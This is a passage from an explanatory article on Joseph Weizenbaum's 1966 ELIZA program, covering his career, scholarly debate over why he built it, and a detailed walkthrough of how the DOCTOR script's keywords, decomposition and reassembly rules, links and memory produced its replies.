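# Weizenbaum's ELIZA and the illusion of understanding in early chatbots

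## Why Weizenbaum built ELIZA

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. It is often considered the first chatbot. In its best-known role, it responded roughly as a psychotherapist might, by finding a keyword in the user's sentence and turning the sentence into a question or remark. It could not work out what the words meant, but some users still felt understood. The tendency to credit simple programs with understanding, feeling or intention later became known as the "ELIZA effect".

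Weizenbaum later became one of the best-known critics of his own field. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that the fact that a computer can do a task does not mean people should give it that task. It is less clear what he wanted from ELIZA when he wrote it a decade earlier, and people who have studied the program disagree.

### From Berlin to Project MAC

Weizenbaum was born in Berlin in 1923 to Jewish parents, escaped Nazi Germany with his family in January 1936, and grew up in the United States. He began a mathematics degree at Wayne State University in Detroit in 1941, but interrupted it to serve as a meteorologist in the Army Air Corps. He could not work on codes because the authorities classed him as an "enemy alien". After the war he finished his studies and helped build a digital computer at Wayne State. By 1956 he was working for General Electric on ERMA, a system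 that processed bank cheques by reading characters printed in magnetic ink. His career up to this point fits Shrager's (2024) description of him in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* as primarily a software engineer.

Weizenbaum went to MIT in 1963 because of SLIP, the Symmetric List Processor, a set of functions that programmers could add to an ordinary language such as Fortran to build, search and rearrange lists of symbols. A sentence is, at its simplest, a list of words, so a program that can take lists apart and put them back together can do the same with English.

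In the acknowledgements of the 1963 SLIP paper, which Shrager reprints, Weizenbaum thanked Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who was trying to model neurosis on a computer. He wrote that some of SLIP's features came from trying to make a "symbol manipulator for the use of behavioral scientists". So he had psychologists in mind as users before he had a conversation program.

ELIZA also needed a computer that would answer while the user waited. In the early 1960s, people normally handed in a job to a large computer and came back later for the printout. MIT's Project MAC, a research programme with money from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, ran a time-sharing system in which one large IBM computer served many people at once by switching quickly between them. Each person sat at a typewriter remotely connected to the computer. In *ELIZA*, the 1966 paper that introduced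 the program, Weizenbaum remarked that time-sharing gave each person "the illusion" of being the only user, and a few pages later he used the same word for what ELIZA did to people.

The user and ELIZA took turns typing on the same typewriter, with no screen. The user could use any ordinary punctuation except the question mark, which the system treated as a command to delete the line. Two carriage returns ended the user's turn, and the program then typed its reply. How long the reply took depended partly on how many other people were using the computer, though Weizenbaum thought the wait need never be intolerable.

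The sample conversation in his paper is still the one most people have seen. A user begins by typing "Men are all alike", and the program prints IN WHAT WAY. When she complains that they're always bugging us about something or other, it prints CAN YOU THINK OF A SPECIFIC EXAMPLE. She types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and it prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. When she adds that he says she's depressed much of the time, it prints I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED. A mention of her mother brings TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. Near the end she types "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come. These replies make it seem as if the program had been listening all along, but the rules that produced them are simple enough to carry out with pencil and paper.

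### The program and the script

The therapist in that conversation comes from a script called DOCTOR, which is separate from ELIZA itself. ELIZA is a general program that reads a script, a data file of keywords and rules, and uses it to answer whatever the user types. With a different script, the same program can play another role or use another language, and Weizenbaum mentioned that scripts already existed in Welsh and German. The program and script are also separate in a 1965 printout that MIT's archives hold under the title *Computer conversations*, where the program comes first and DOCTOR follows as an attachment.

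Most later accounts treat ELIZA and its therapist script as the same thing. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Shrager and has worked through Weizenbaum's papers, attribute this to the many copies of the program that presented the therapist as the whole system. They have found traces of many other scripts, including one for tutoring in mathematics and one that discussed a poem by Barry Spacks. Berry (2024) quotes Weizenbaum's memory of a student, Steve Ward, who wrote a script that parodied the way President Nixon talked.

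Some of this variety came after the 1966 paper, in which Weizenbaum wrote that the only serious scripts so far made the program respond roughly like certain psychotherapists. ELIZA was designed from the start to be general, but early users mostly ran the DOCTOR script.

Weizenbaum had in mind Rogerian therapists, who practise Carl Rogers's client-centred psychotherapy. *Talking to Ourselves* (Khullar, 2023), a New Yorker article, explains that patients in this therapy decide where the conversation goes, and much of what the therapist says repeats their own words. Such a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid, which suited a program that held almost no information about the world.

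Weizenbaum named ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. He chose the name because users could keep improving the program's command of language, as a teacher might. He added that the program, like Shaw's heroine, could be made to "appear even more civilized", but that how appearance related to reality was a matter for the playwright.

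### Gomoku and the art of fooling people

Weizenbaum had already written about appearance and reality in 1962, when he was still at General Electric. *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* (Weizenbaum, 1962), an article of just over two pages in the trade magazine *Datamation*, described a strategy for gomoku, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and each tries to get five in a row. Weizenbaum devised the strategy, and a colleague, R. C. Shepardson, wrote the program, which could beat novices. Weizenbaum called the strategy simple and claimed little for it as a way of playing, but he liked that the program kept up a "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" (quoted in Shrager).

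Weizenbaum's article opens by criticizing artificial intelligence, and "heuristic programming" in particular. *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck, 1964) explained this term of the period to readers of *Fortune* as referring to programs that use rules of thumb and educated guesses instead of running through every alternative. Weizenbaum started from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that people tend to find a result intelligent when they cannot see how the machine arrived at it. Once they do see, they often feel a little fooled, and they dismiss the same behaviour as "merely mechanical".

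From this Weizenbaum drew a mock conclusion. If Minsky was right, then anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time, and it should be possible to measure how well he has done:

*success = share of observers fooled × length of time they stay fooled*

By this measure, a program that fools half its audience for ten minutes does as well as one that fools everybody for five. How well the program plays gomoku doesn't affect the score. Weizenbaum added that programs so tangled that even their author can no longer follow them "obviously have the highest IQ's".

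Whether a program looks intelligent depends a great deal on what the observer knows about it. This idea predates ELIZA. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) points to a 1948 report in which the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that whether behaviour looks intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing we are observing. In the test Turing published in 1950, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. He hoped that after some fifty years of work a machine might learn enough to pass. According to Gonçalves, Weizenbaum had a different project, which left out learning. He wanted to find out how simple a machine could be and still have people attribute intelligence to it.

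The 1966 paper continues the argument of the *Datamation* piece. Weizenbaum wrote that to explain a program is to explain it away, because a reader who has followed its workings moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. He said he wanted to change readers' minds about ELIZA in this way, and that "few programs ever needed it more". By his old formula, he was publishing the rules to lower his own score.

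### A caricature or a research platform?

The usual account of why Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA comes from Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him for *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI. In the passage that Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum became interested in language, met Colby, and at MIT wrote a short, tricky program that answered simple questions. He began to wonder whether simple rules could give seemingly complex responses. Many mornings he drove to work with a neighbour, Victor Yngve, who had developed a programming language for matching patterns, and he thought of trying patterns in English sentences. ELIZA was the result, and McCorduck writes that its purpose was to "simulate—or caricature, as Weizenbaum himself suggests" the conversation between a Rogerian analyst and a patient. Khullar goes further, writing that Weizenbaum made the program as satire because he doubted that computers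 could simulate meaningful human interaction.

Shrager thinks Weizenbaum instead built ELIZA as a platform for research on interpretation, the process by which people assign meaning to what they experience. In his view, DOCTOR was only the example Weizenbaum needed to show the platform working, and its users would have been the research subjects.

One argument that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study its users rests partly on the title of his 1966 paper, which calls ELIZA a program "For the Study of Natural Language Communication Between Man And Machine". The title is only suggestive, because it would fit a paper about the programming problems of getting a computer to converse just as well. Most of the paper is about those problems: how to find the important keyword, how to choose a rule, and what to print when there is no keyword.

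The experiments that Weizenbaum proposed in one paragraph of his discussion section matter more. They address proper research questions about people. Some subjects would sit at a typewriter and believe that a person in another room was writing the replies. The experimenter would then make the program worse in controlled steps to find the point at which they stopped believing this. Other subjects would know from the start that they were talking to a machine, and the experimenter would study what the conversation led them to believe about it. Weizenbaum also asked how much the initial instructions to the subject mattered. He reported that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He called this a striking form of Turing's test and wondered what design would make it rigorous.

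Shrager's best evidence is an outline, hand-signed by Weizenbaum, for a second paper to accompany the first. Shrager and his colleagues found it in the MIT archives, and ELIZAGEN, the website he founded on the program's history, announced it in March 2024. The outline covers experiments on miscommunication and how people repair it, as well as uses of ELIZA in education, and ends with the instruction "Build a mathematical model." According to Shrager, the first page immediately takes up the case in which someone feels understood while the other party has grasped only a fragment. Weizenbaum would hardly have planned all this if he had merely written a parody. Unlike the McCorduck interview, the outline dates from before the program was famous and before he had turned against AI.

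Still, Weizenbaum's plan for using ELIZA doesn't establish why he wrote it. Shrager himself thinks it exceedingly likely that Weizenbaum had already watched people talk intimately to ELIZA by the time he wrote the 1966 paper. If so, the idea of using it as a research platform may have been a response to what he saw, after the program already existed. Weizenbaum never turned the outline into a paper or ran the experiments. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA for research in psychology, which shows that the program was fit for such work but not what Weizenbaum had meant it for.

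The claim in the subtitle of Shrager's paper that ELIZA "was not intended as a chatbot at all" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the 1966 discussion. Weizenbaum wrote there about an augmented ELIZA that would have a store of information about the world, learn from the people it talked to and slowly build up a picture of each of them. He wanted a better conversation program, one he hoped would be "an interesting and even useful conversational partner". The publisher's description of *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), which Shrager co-wrote with Ciston, Berry and colleagues, is more moderate than his paper. It says that Weizenbaum made a chatbot within a conversational programming environment.

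A third possibility, closer to the gomoku article than the other two, is that ELIZA was a demonstration. Kent Pitman, who took Weizenbaum's introductory programming course at MIT in the late 1970s and wrote a version of the program, told ELIZAGEN that ELIZA was meant to be simple and to show how even a tiny program could seem smart. Pitman was speaking from memory decades later, but Weizenbaum had written much the same in 1966, when he said that most of ELIZA's elegance came from maintaining the illusion of understanding "with so little machinery".

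Much of the disagreement comes from treating ELIZA, the program, and DOCTOR, its therapist script, as one thing. "Caricature" is a fair description of DOCTOR but not of ELIZA, which would run a script about arithmetic just as readily. Weizenbaum also had a practical reason for choosing a therapist. He explains in the 1966 paper that the role let him do without any stored knowledge of the world. For the program itself, the evidence favours a mixture of motives. Weizenbaum had a new list-processing tool and wanted to see how far simple rules would go in conversation. He had also been interested for years in how easily such rules impress people, and at some point before or soon after the program worked, he saw that he could use it to study people. Shrager is right that this research interest was real and that DOCTOR's fame obscured it. His claim that it came first is a conjecture, and he calls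 his account a hypothesis. Weizenbaum foresaw the confusion and warned in the paper that the psychological script might "run away with what it is supposed to illustrate".

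## How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

To explain ELIZA's method, Weizenbaum asked readers to imagine a foreigner who knows little English but has a very good ear. Someone tells him "I am very unhappy these days", and he understands only the words "I am". He wants to seem interested, so he asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He can repeat whatever follows "I am" without knowing what it means.

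The foreigner needs a template that finds the words he knows and sets the others aside, along with a pattern for building an answer from the pieces. ELIZA's templates are its decomposition rules, and the patterns for its answers are its reassembly rules. Weizenbaum showed how to write them with a slightly harder sentence, "It seems that you hate me", of which the foreigner catches only "you" and "me". The decomposition rule is:

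`(0 YOU 0 ME)`

Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The rule fits any sentence that contains "you" and ends in "me", and it cuts this one into four numbered parts:

(1) It seems that (2) you (3) hate (4) me

The reassembly rule is `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)`. The program replaces the 3 with part 3 and leaves out part 1, so the reply is WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU.

A number in a reassembly rule refers to a part of the sentence, but a number other than 0 in a decomposition rule specifies how many words must appear in that place. `(0 YOU 1 ME)` would also fit "It seems that you hate me", but not "It seems you hate and love me", which has three words between "you" and "me".

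### Looking up the words

A script contains many templates, and most of them have nothing to do with any given sentence. ELIZA therefore looks for keywords first and then tries only the rules that belong to them. Most of a script is a list of entries, one for each keyword, with this layout:

```
(KEYWORD = SUBSTITUTE  rank
    ((decomposition rule) (reassembly rule) (reassembly rule) ...)
    ((decomposition rule) (reassembly rule) ...))
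```

An entry can leave out the substitute, the rank or the rules. Weizenbaum wrote that the largest dictionary tried so far held about 50 keywords. The DOCTOR script printed with his paper has a little over 60 entries, but many only swap one word for another or label a word.

ELIZA reads the user's text from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. Comparing each word with every keyword in turn would be slow, especially since nearly all words match none of them, so Weizenbaum used hashing. When ELIZA loads a script, it runs each keyword through a calculation that turns the word into a number between 0 and 127. The same word always gives the same number. For example, ALWAYS gives 14, so ELIZA stores its entry in slot 14 of a table with 128 slots.

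For each word the user typed, ELIZA repeated the calculation and looked only in the resulting slot. No slot held more than two keywords, so ELIZA compared each word with at most two entries. Weizenbaum noted that the program often took less time to determine that a word was not a keyword than to find one that was.

### Cutting the text down to one phrase

The scan also shortens the text. ELIZA treats a comma or a full stop as the end of a phrase. If it reaches one before finding a keyword, it deletes everything up to that point and continues scanning. If it has already found a keyword, it deletes everything that follows, so it answers only one phrase however much the user types.

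In "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA discards "Well" at the comma and processes the rest of the sentence, because WELL is not a keyword in the DOCTOR script. YES is a keyword, so if the sentence had begun with "Yes" instead, ELIZA would have deleted everything after the comma and printed YOU SEEM QUITE POSITIVE.

ELIZA also treated the word "but" as the end of a phrase, though Weizenbaum's paper doesn't mention this. Marino and Berry (2024), in *Reading ELIZA*, report that the rules produce the published conversation only if "but" works like a comma. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, quotes the line of the recovered program that tests for a full stop, a comma or BUT.

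The line that needs a cut at "but" is the user's remark that the program is "not very aggressive but I think you don't want me to notice that". The published reply is WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE. Without the cut, the same rule would have copied the rest of her sentence too, and the question would have ended with BUT YOU THINK I DON'T WANT YOU TO NOTICE THAT.

### Swapping the pronouns

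While ELIZA scans the text, it also swaps words so that the reply can address the user. In DOCTOR, MY becomes YOUR, I becomes YOU, and AM becomes ARE, while YOUR becomes MY and YOU becomes I. ELIZA makes these swaps whatever the rest of the sentence says. Some entries only swap a word, such as `(ME = YOU)`, which has no rules, so ELIZA replaces ME with YOU but does not count it as a keyword.

By the time ELIZA tries its decomposition rules, then, the pronouns have already changed places. Weizenbaum skipped this step in his example about hating, presumably to keep it simple. His rule `(0 YOU 0 ME)` could never fit anything in DOCTOR, because every ME has turned into YOU before the matching starts. "It seems that you hate me" reaches the rules as IT SEEMS THAT I HATE YOU, and the rule that catches it in the printed script is:

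`(0 I 0 YOU)`

The script files this rule under YOU, the keyword the user typed, although the rule itself uses I in place of that word. HATE is again part 3. The first reply on the list is WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU, so DOCTOR would answer WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU. The reply in the paper's example is third on the list.

The swapped text is often bad English. "You are very helpful", another of Weizenbaum's examples, turns into I ARE VERY HELPFUL. The user never sees this, because the rule for I ARE copies only the words that follow into a reply that already has the correct verb, such as WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM VERY HELPFUL.

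### Ranks and the keystack

A sentence often contains several keywords, and the first is not always the best one to answer. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me", where both I and EVERYBODY are keywords. If ELIZA answered the first keyword, it would print YOU SAY YOU KNOW EVERYBODY LAUGHED AT YOU, which is grammatical but misses the user's complaint. Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody", "always" or "nobody" are very often thinking of a particular person or event, so he wanted ELIZA to ask about that.

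Weizenbaum gave each keyword a rank, which is zero unless the script sets another number. As ELIZA scans a sentence, it adds the keywords it finds to a list called the keystack. If a new keyword has a higher rank than every keyword before it, ELIZA puts it on top. Otherwise, the keyword goes to the bottom. After the scan, ELIZA uses the top keyword to form its reply.

In the printed DOCTOR script, the keyword I has rank 0 and the keyword EVERYBODY has rank 2. ELIZA finds I first, then places EVERYBODY above it because of its higher rank and uses the rules for EVERYBODY. Weizenbaum's sample reply, "Who in particular are you thinking of", is not in the script. The script's first reply for EVERYBODY is "REALLY, EVERYBODY", and the third is "CAN YOU THINK OF ANYONE IN PARTICULAR".

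When two keywords have the same rank, ELIZA uses the one that came first. In the published conversation, the user says that her father is afraid of everybody. MY and EVERYBODY both have rank 2 (Weizenbaum gives MY a rank of 5 in the text of the paper, but only as an illustration). MY comes earlier, so the program asks about her father. If EVERYBODY had been ranked 3, the program would have replied REALLY, EVERYBODY.

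DOCTOR gives its highest rank, 50, to the keywords COMPUTER, MACHINE and their plurals. A user who typed "I dreamt that my mother hated my computer" would therefore get the reply DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU, and the words "dreamt" and "mother" would have no effect on it.

### Matching a sentence against the rules

Once ELIZA has chosen a keyword, it tries that keyword's decomposition rules in the order in which the script lists them and uses the first one that fits. The rules can contain two more kinds of placeholder:

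- **Tags.** A script can attach labels to a word. DOCTOR tags MOTHER, FATHER, SISTER, WIFE and several other words as FAMILY, and FEEL, THINK, BELIEVE and WISH as BELIEF. In a rule, `(/FAMILY)` fits any one word with that tag.
- **Word lists.** A star in front of several words means that any one of them will do, so `(*WANT NEED)` fits either "want" or "need".

Each placeholder of this kind counts as one numbered part. Weizenbaum took the sentence "Consider my aged mother as well as me" and the rule `(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)`. The parts are CONSIDER, YOUR, AGED, MOTHER, and the words after MOTHER. (He left the final ME as it was, though DOCTOR would have changed it to YOU.)

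This is enough to follow "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" from start to finish:

1. ELIZA finds no keyword in WELL and deletes it at the comma.
2. It finds MY, which has rank 2, puts it on the keystack and replaces it with YOUR.
3. It replaces ME with YOU. The text is now YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.
4. It tries the first rule for MY, `(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)`. The script doesn't tag BOYFRIEND as family, so the rule fails.
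5. It tries the next rule, `(0 YOUR 0)`. Part 1 is empty, part 2 is YOUR, and part 3 is BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.
6. The first reassembly rule is `(YOUR 3)`, so ELIZA prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

The reply is the user's sentence after the swaps. Because MY was the top keyword, ELIZA also stored a transformed copy in its MEMORY and used that copy in the last line of the conversation.

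If the script had listed `(0 YOUR 0)` first, ELIZA would never have used the family rule, because `(0 YOUR 0)` matches every sentence containing YOUR. Pruijt (2006), in *Social Interaction with Computers*, found that rule order mattered when he had students write rules for a version of ELIZA that played a research adviser. They had to specify where each new rule belonged in the list, because a specific rule is rarely used when it comes after a general one.

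DOCTOR's twelve decomposition rules for the keyword I are ordered the same way. A rule near the top looks for "I am" followed by a word such as "unhappy". It matches "I am very unhappy these days", and its first reply is I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE UNHAPPY. The sentence therefore never reaches the more general "I am" rule near the end of the list, which has the foreigner's HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN among its replies. The last rule, `(0)`, matches any text and gives replies such as YOU SAY followed by the whole sentence.

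### Links between keywords

Several keywords often need the same rules, so in an ELIZA script the rules can be defined once and linked to from other entries. The whole DOCTOR entry for "how" is `(HOW (=WHAT))`, which sends the program to the rules for WHAT. The published conversation opens with another example, "Men are all alike", in which ALIKE has rank 10 and outranks ARE. The entry for ALIKE contains only the link `(=DIT)`. DIT is a made-up keyword that holds the replies about similarity, the first of which is IN WHAT WAY.

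A link can also take the place of a reply. For questions such as "Am I sick", the script lists four replies of its own and then `(=WHAT)`. The fifth time a user asks a question of this form, ELIZA uses a reply listed under the keyword WHAT, such as WHY DO YOU ASK. Hay (2024), a programmer who compared the three surviving scripts of the period, counts ten keywords in the published DOCTOR script with links among their replies.

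NEWKEY, another entry that can stand in place of a reply, makes ELIZA give up on the current keyword and go to the next one on the keystack. The word "like" shows why Weizenbaum needed it. In "You are like my father", it makes a comparison, but in "I like my job" it doesn't. DOCTOR separates the two with this entry:

`(LIKE 10 ((0 (*AM IS ARE WAS) 0 LIKE 0) (=DIT)) ((0) (NEWKEY)))`

If AM, IS, ARE or WAS comes somewhere before LIKE, ELIZA uses one of its replies about similarity. Otherwise it drops LIKE and looks for another keyword.

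ELIZA can try a lower-ranked keyword before a higher-ranked one. In "I like my job", it finds I (rank 0) first, then puts LIKE (rank 10) on top of the keystack because LIKE has a higher rank. MY (rank 2) doesn't outrank LIKE, so it goes to the bottom, below I. When NEWKEY sends ELIZA to the next keyword, it therefore uses I and prints YOU SAY YOU LIKE YOUR JOB. Weizenbaum knew that the keystack could be out of order below the top. He wrote that it was nearly in order, and in any case "useful and interesting".

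PRE rewrites the sentence before following a link. DOCTOR uses it only for the contractions "I'm" and "you're", so that they can share the rules for "I am" and "you are". The entry for "I'm" is:

`(I'M = YOU'RE ((0 YOU'RE 0) (PRE (YOU ARE 3) (=I))))`

The user's line about depression passes through this entry. She types "He says I'm depressed much of the time", and the scan turns I'M into YOU'RE. The rule then splits the text into HE SAYS, YOU'RE, and DEPRESSED MUCH OF THE TIME. PRE builds a new sentence from YOU ARE and part 3, which gives YOU ARE DEPRESSED MUCH OF THE TIME, and the link passes it on to the rules for I. The one that fits is:

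`(0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0)`

DEPRESSED is part 5. The first reply is `(I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5)`, so the program prints I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED. This sounds sympathetic, but the reply no longer reflects that this was her boyfriend's opinion. PRE dropped HE SAYS, which left the program with the same sentence it would have had if she had said it about herself.

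Next she types "It's true. I am unhappy." ELIZA finds no keyword in "It's true", so it deletes those words when it reaches the full stop and turns the rest into YOU ARE UNHAPPY. It doesn't need PRE this time, because I is already the top keyword. The same decomposition rule fits, with UNHAPPY as part 5. ELIZA has already used the first reply, so it prints the second, DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE UNHAPPY.

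Links and PRE make ELIZA more powerful than DOCTOR needs, and the extra power doesn't make DOCTOR any more intelligent. A script can rewrite a sentence, pass it to another keyword and rewrite it again, so it can continue a calculation for as long as needed. Hay, writing as anthay in *Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*, notes that he helped show the 1966 program to be Turing complete, meaning that with the right script and enough time and memory, it could carry out any computation that a modern computer can.

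### Taking the replies in turn

ELIZA goes through its replies in a fixed order rather than choosing them at random. Each decomposition rule has its own list of replies and a number that records which one the program used last. The next time the rule fits, ELIZA takes the next reply, and after the last one it starts again from the top. A user therefore sees a repeat only after seeing every reply under that rule.

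ELIZA takes longer to repeat a reply when a keyword has a longer list of them. Hay found that WHAT had only three replies in the earliest surviving version of DOCTOR. In the next version it had nine, and HOW and WHEN used the same nine because they now linked to WHAT.

Four rules in the published conversation come into play more than once. Sorted by rule, they look like this:

| Rule | Text after the cuts and swaps | Reply used |
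|---|---|---|
| MY: `(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)` | PERHAPS YOU COULD LEARN TO GET ALONG WITH YOUR MOTHER | 1st: TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY |
| | YOUR MOTHER TAKES CARE OF YOU | 2nd: WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5 |
| | YOUR FATHER | 3rd: YOUR 4 |
| | YOUR FATHER IS AFRAID OF EVERYBODY | 4th: WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR 4 |
| DIT: `(0)` | MEN ARE ALL ALIKE | 1st: IN WHAT WAY |
| | I ARE LIKE YOUR FATHER IN SOME WAYS | 2nd: WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE |
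| I: `(0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0)` | YOU ARE DEPRESSED MUCH OF THE TIME | 1st: I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5 |
| | YOU ARE UNHAPPY | 2nd: DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE 5 |
| YOU: `(0 I ARE 0)` | I ARE NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE | 1st: WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4 |
| | I ARE AFRAID OF YOU | 2nd: DOES IT PLEASE YOU TO BELIEVE I AM 4 |

ELIZA's four remarks about her family are the four replies under one rule, in the order Weizenbaum typed them, although they seem to show growing curiosity about her parents. If she had mentioned a relative again, ELIZA would probably have repeated TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY.

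This conversation may not have taken place as printed. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed it for the paper or heavily cleaned up a real one. Marino and Berry found handwritten edits on copies of it in the archive. They don't believe he made it up, but they think he used it to adjust the program until the dialogue had more resonance.

The replies, at least, look genuine. Fourteen of the user's fifteen inputs contain a keyword, and the printed reply to each is the next one due under the matching rule, counting from a freshly loaded script. The fifteenth, "Bullies", has no keyword, and its reply comes from MEMORY.

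Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, tested this by running the recovered program on an emulator of the original computer. They gave it the printed script, after correcting misprints such as lines repeated where the printout folded. The program reproduced the conversation except in two places, where the script relies on features that this slightly earlier version lacked. So Weizenbaum may well have written or tidied up what the user says, perhaps to show as many rules as possible, but the answers are what ELIZA would have printed.

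### The whole procedure

In outline, and with the "but" that the paper leaves out, ELIZA does this with each input:

```
keystack = empty

for each word, from left to right:
    if it is a comma, a full stop or BUT:
        if keystack is empty: delete the text up to here and go on
        otherwise: delete the rest of the text and stop scanning
    if the script has rules for the word:
        if its rank beats every rank so far: put it on top of keystack
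        otherwise: put it at the bottom
    if the script has a substitute for the word: swap it in

if keystack is empty: print a stored or stock remark and finish

key = top of keystack
repeat:
    find the first rule under key that fits the text
    if it is a link (=OTHER): set key to OTHER and repeat
    take the next reply in turn under that rule
    if the reply is (=OTHER): set key to OTHER
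    if it is (PRE ... (=OTHER)): rebuild the text, set key to OTHER
    if it is (NEWKEY): remove the top of keystack, set key to the new top
        (if none is left: print a stock remark and finish)
    otherwise: fill in the numbered parts, print the reply and finish
```

Readers can check a trace without working through the script by hand by using *Try ELIZA*, ELIZA Archaeology's web page with a re-creation of the program and the 1966 script. The page has a command that shows how ELIZA arrived at its latest reply.

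### Where the rules go wrong

The same steps can produce nonsense. Suppose a user types "I am not happy". The scan turns this into YOU ARE NOT HAPPY, and I is the top keyword. The rule for sad words fails, because HAPPY is not among them. Next comes a rule for cheerful ones:

`(0 YOU ARE 0 (*HAPPY ELATED GLAD BETTER) 0)`

The sentence fits the pattern, with NOT as part 4 and HAPPY as part 5. The first reply is `(HOW HAVE I HELPED YOU TO BE 5)`, so ELIZA prints HOW HAVE I HELPED YOU TO BE HAPPY. The 0 between ARE and the list is meant to allow harmless words like "very" or "so", but it also allows "not". "I am not depressed" goes wrong in the same way, and ELIZA responds with sympathy.

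Pronouns cause other failures. English uses "you" as both subject and object, but the first person has separate forms, "I" and "me". ELIZA always changes "you" to I, so "I am angry with you" becomes YOU ARE ANGRY WITH I. The first rule that matches this is `(0 YOU ARE 0)`. ELIZA copies part 4, ANGRY WITH I, into the rule's first reply and prints IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE ANGRY WITH I THAT YOU CAME TO ME.

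Weizenbaum avoided this problem for some sentences. "I love you" becomes YOU LOVE I, which fits the rule `(0 YOU 0 I 0)`. The rule's first reply reuses only the words between the two pronouns: PERHAPS IN YOUR FANTASY WE LOVE EACH OTHER. The angry sentence would also fit this rule and produce a grammatical reply: PERHAPS IN YOUR FANTASY WE ARE ANGRY WITH EACH OTHER. ELIZA never applies the rule to that sentence, because `(0 YOU ARE 0)` comes earlier in the list.

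Lane and colleagues print examples of the recovered program's output. When one of them typed "your spoon is too big", a later reply in the cycle was WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG. This reply comes from the rule `(0 MY 0)`, in which part 3 is everything after MY. The template `(WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN 3)` works if the user's sentence ends at the noun, as in "She took your spoon". Here the sentence continued, so ELIZA copied "is too big" along with "spoon".

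The rules for MY have the opposite weakness. One of their replies, `(IS IT IMPORTANT TO YOU THAT 2 3)`, needs a verb in part 3. "My dog ran away" would produce a sensible question, but "I miss my dog" would produce IS IT IMPORTANT TO YOU THAT YOUR DOG. The program cannot distinguish these cases because a 0 matches a lone noun as well as a whole clause.

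## Replies without a keyword, and what ELIZA could not do

Many ordinary sentences, such as "It rained again yesterday," contain no keyword. One of the fundamental technical problems Weizenbaum listed for ELIZA was how to respond "intelligently" (the quotation marks are his) when it found no keyword.

His simpler solution was a list called NONE, which every script must include. It has one decomposition rule, `(0)`, which fits any text, and a set of remarks that would suit almost any text. DOCTOR's four remarks are I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY, PLEASE GO ON, and two questions asking what the user's remark suggests to her and how strongly she feels about the subject.

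ELIZA uses the remarks in NONE in order, as it does its other replies. It also uses them when NEWKEY has emptied the keystack. In "Most people like dogs", for example, the only keyword is LIKE. The sentence makes no comparison, so ELIZA drops LIKE and prints a remark from NONE.

### Storing a line for later

The other solution, MEMORY, lets ELIZA return to something the user typed earlier. Weizenbaum described its effect as more spectacular. DOCTOR's MEMORY entry names one keyword, MY, and gives four templates for turning the user's sentence into a later reply. The second template is:

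`(0 YOUR 0 = EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR 3)`

The left side of this template splits the text and the right side builds the new line, so "My dog ran away" would become EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR DOG RAN AWAY. The other three templates split the text in the same way. The first produces a suggestion to discuss further why the user's statement is so, the third puts BUT before the user's words, and the fourth produces a question about whether THAT has anything to do with them.

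MY is otherwise an ordinary keyword. Whenever it is the top keyword in a sentence, ELIZA first transforms a copy of the sentence with one of the four templates and stores the result, then answers the original in the usual way. A script can name only one keyword for this purpose and must supply exactly four templates. MY is a sensible choice for a therapist, since people tend to use it when they mention their relatives, jobs and troubles.

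ELIZA prints the lines in the store in the order it added them, and deletes each line after printing it.

Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA picks one of the four templates at random, but in his recovered code the last word of the text determines the choice. The program hashes that word with the same kind of calculation it uses to look up keywords, and the result is a number from 0 to 3, one for each template. Two sentences that end in the same word therefore always get the same template. A user would hardly notice this, but it means that the same inputs always produce the same conversation.

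### The counter

The 1966 paper is vague about when ELIZA uses a stored line. Weizenbaum wrote only that the text must have no keywords, the store must not be empty, and "a certain counting mechanism" must be "in a particular state". In *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, Hay recalls being disappointed by this. He wanted to talk to ELIZA exactly as people had in 1966, and without this detail he couldn't know whether a re-creation was giving the right replies.

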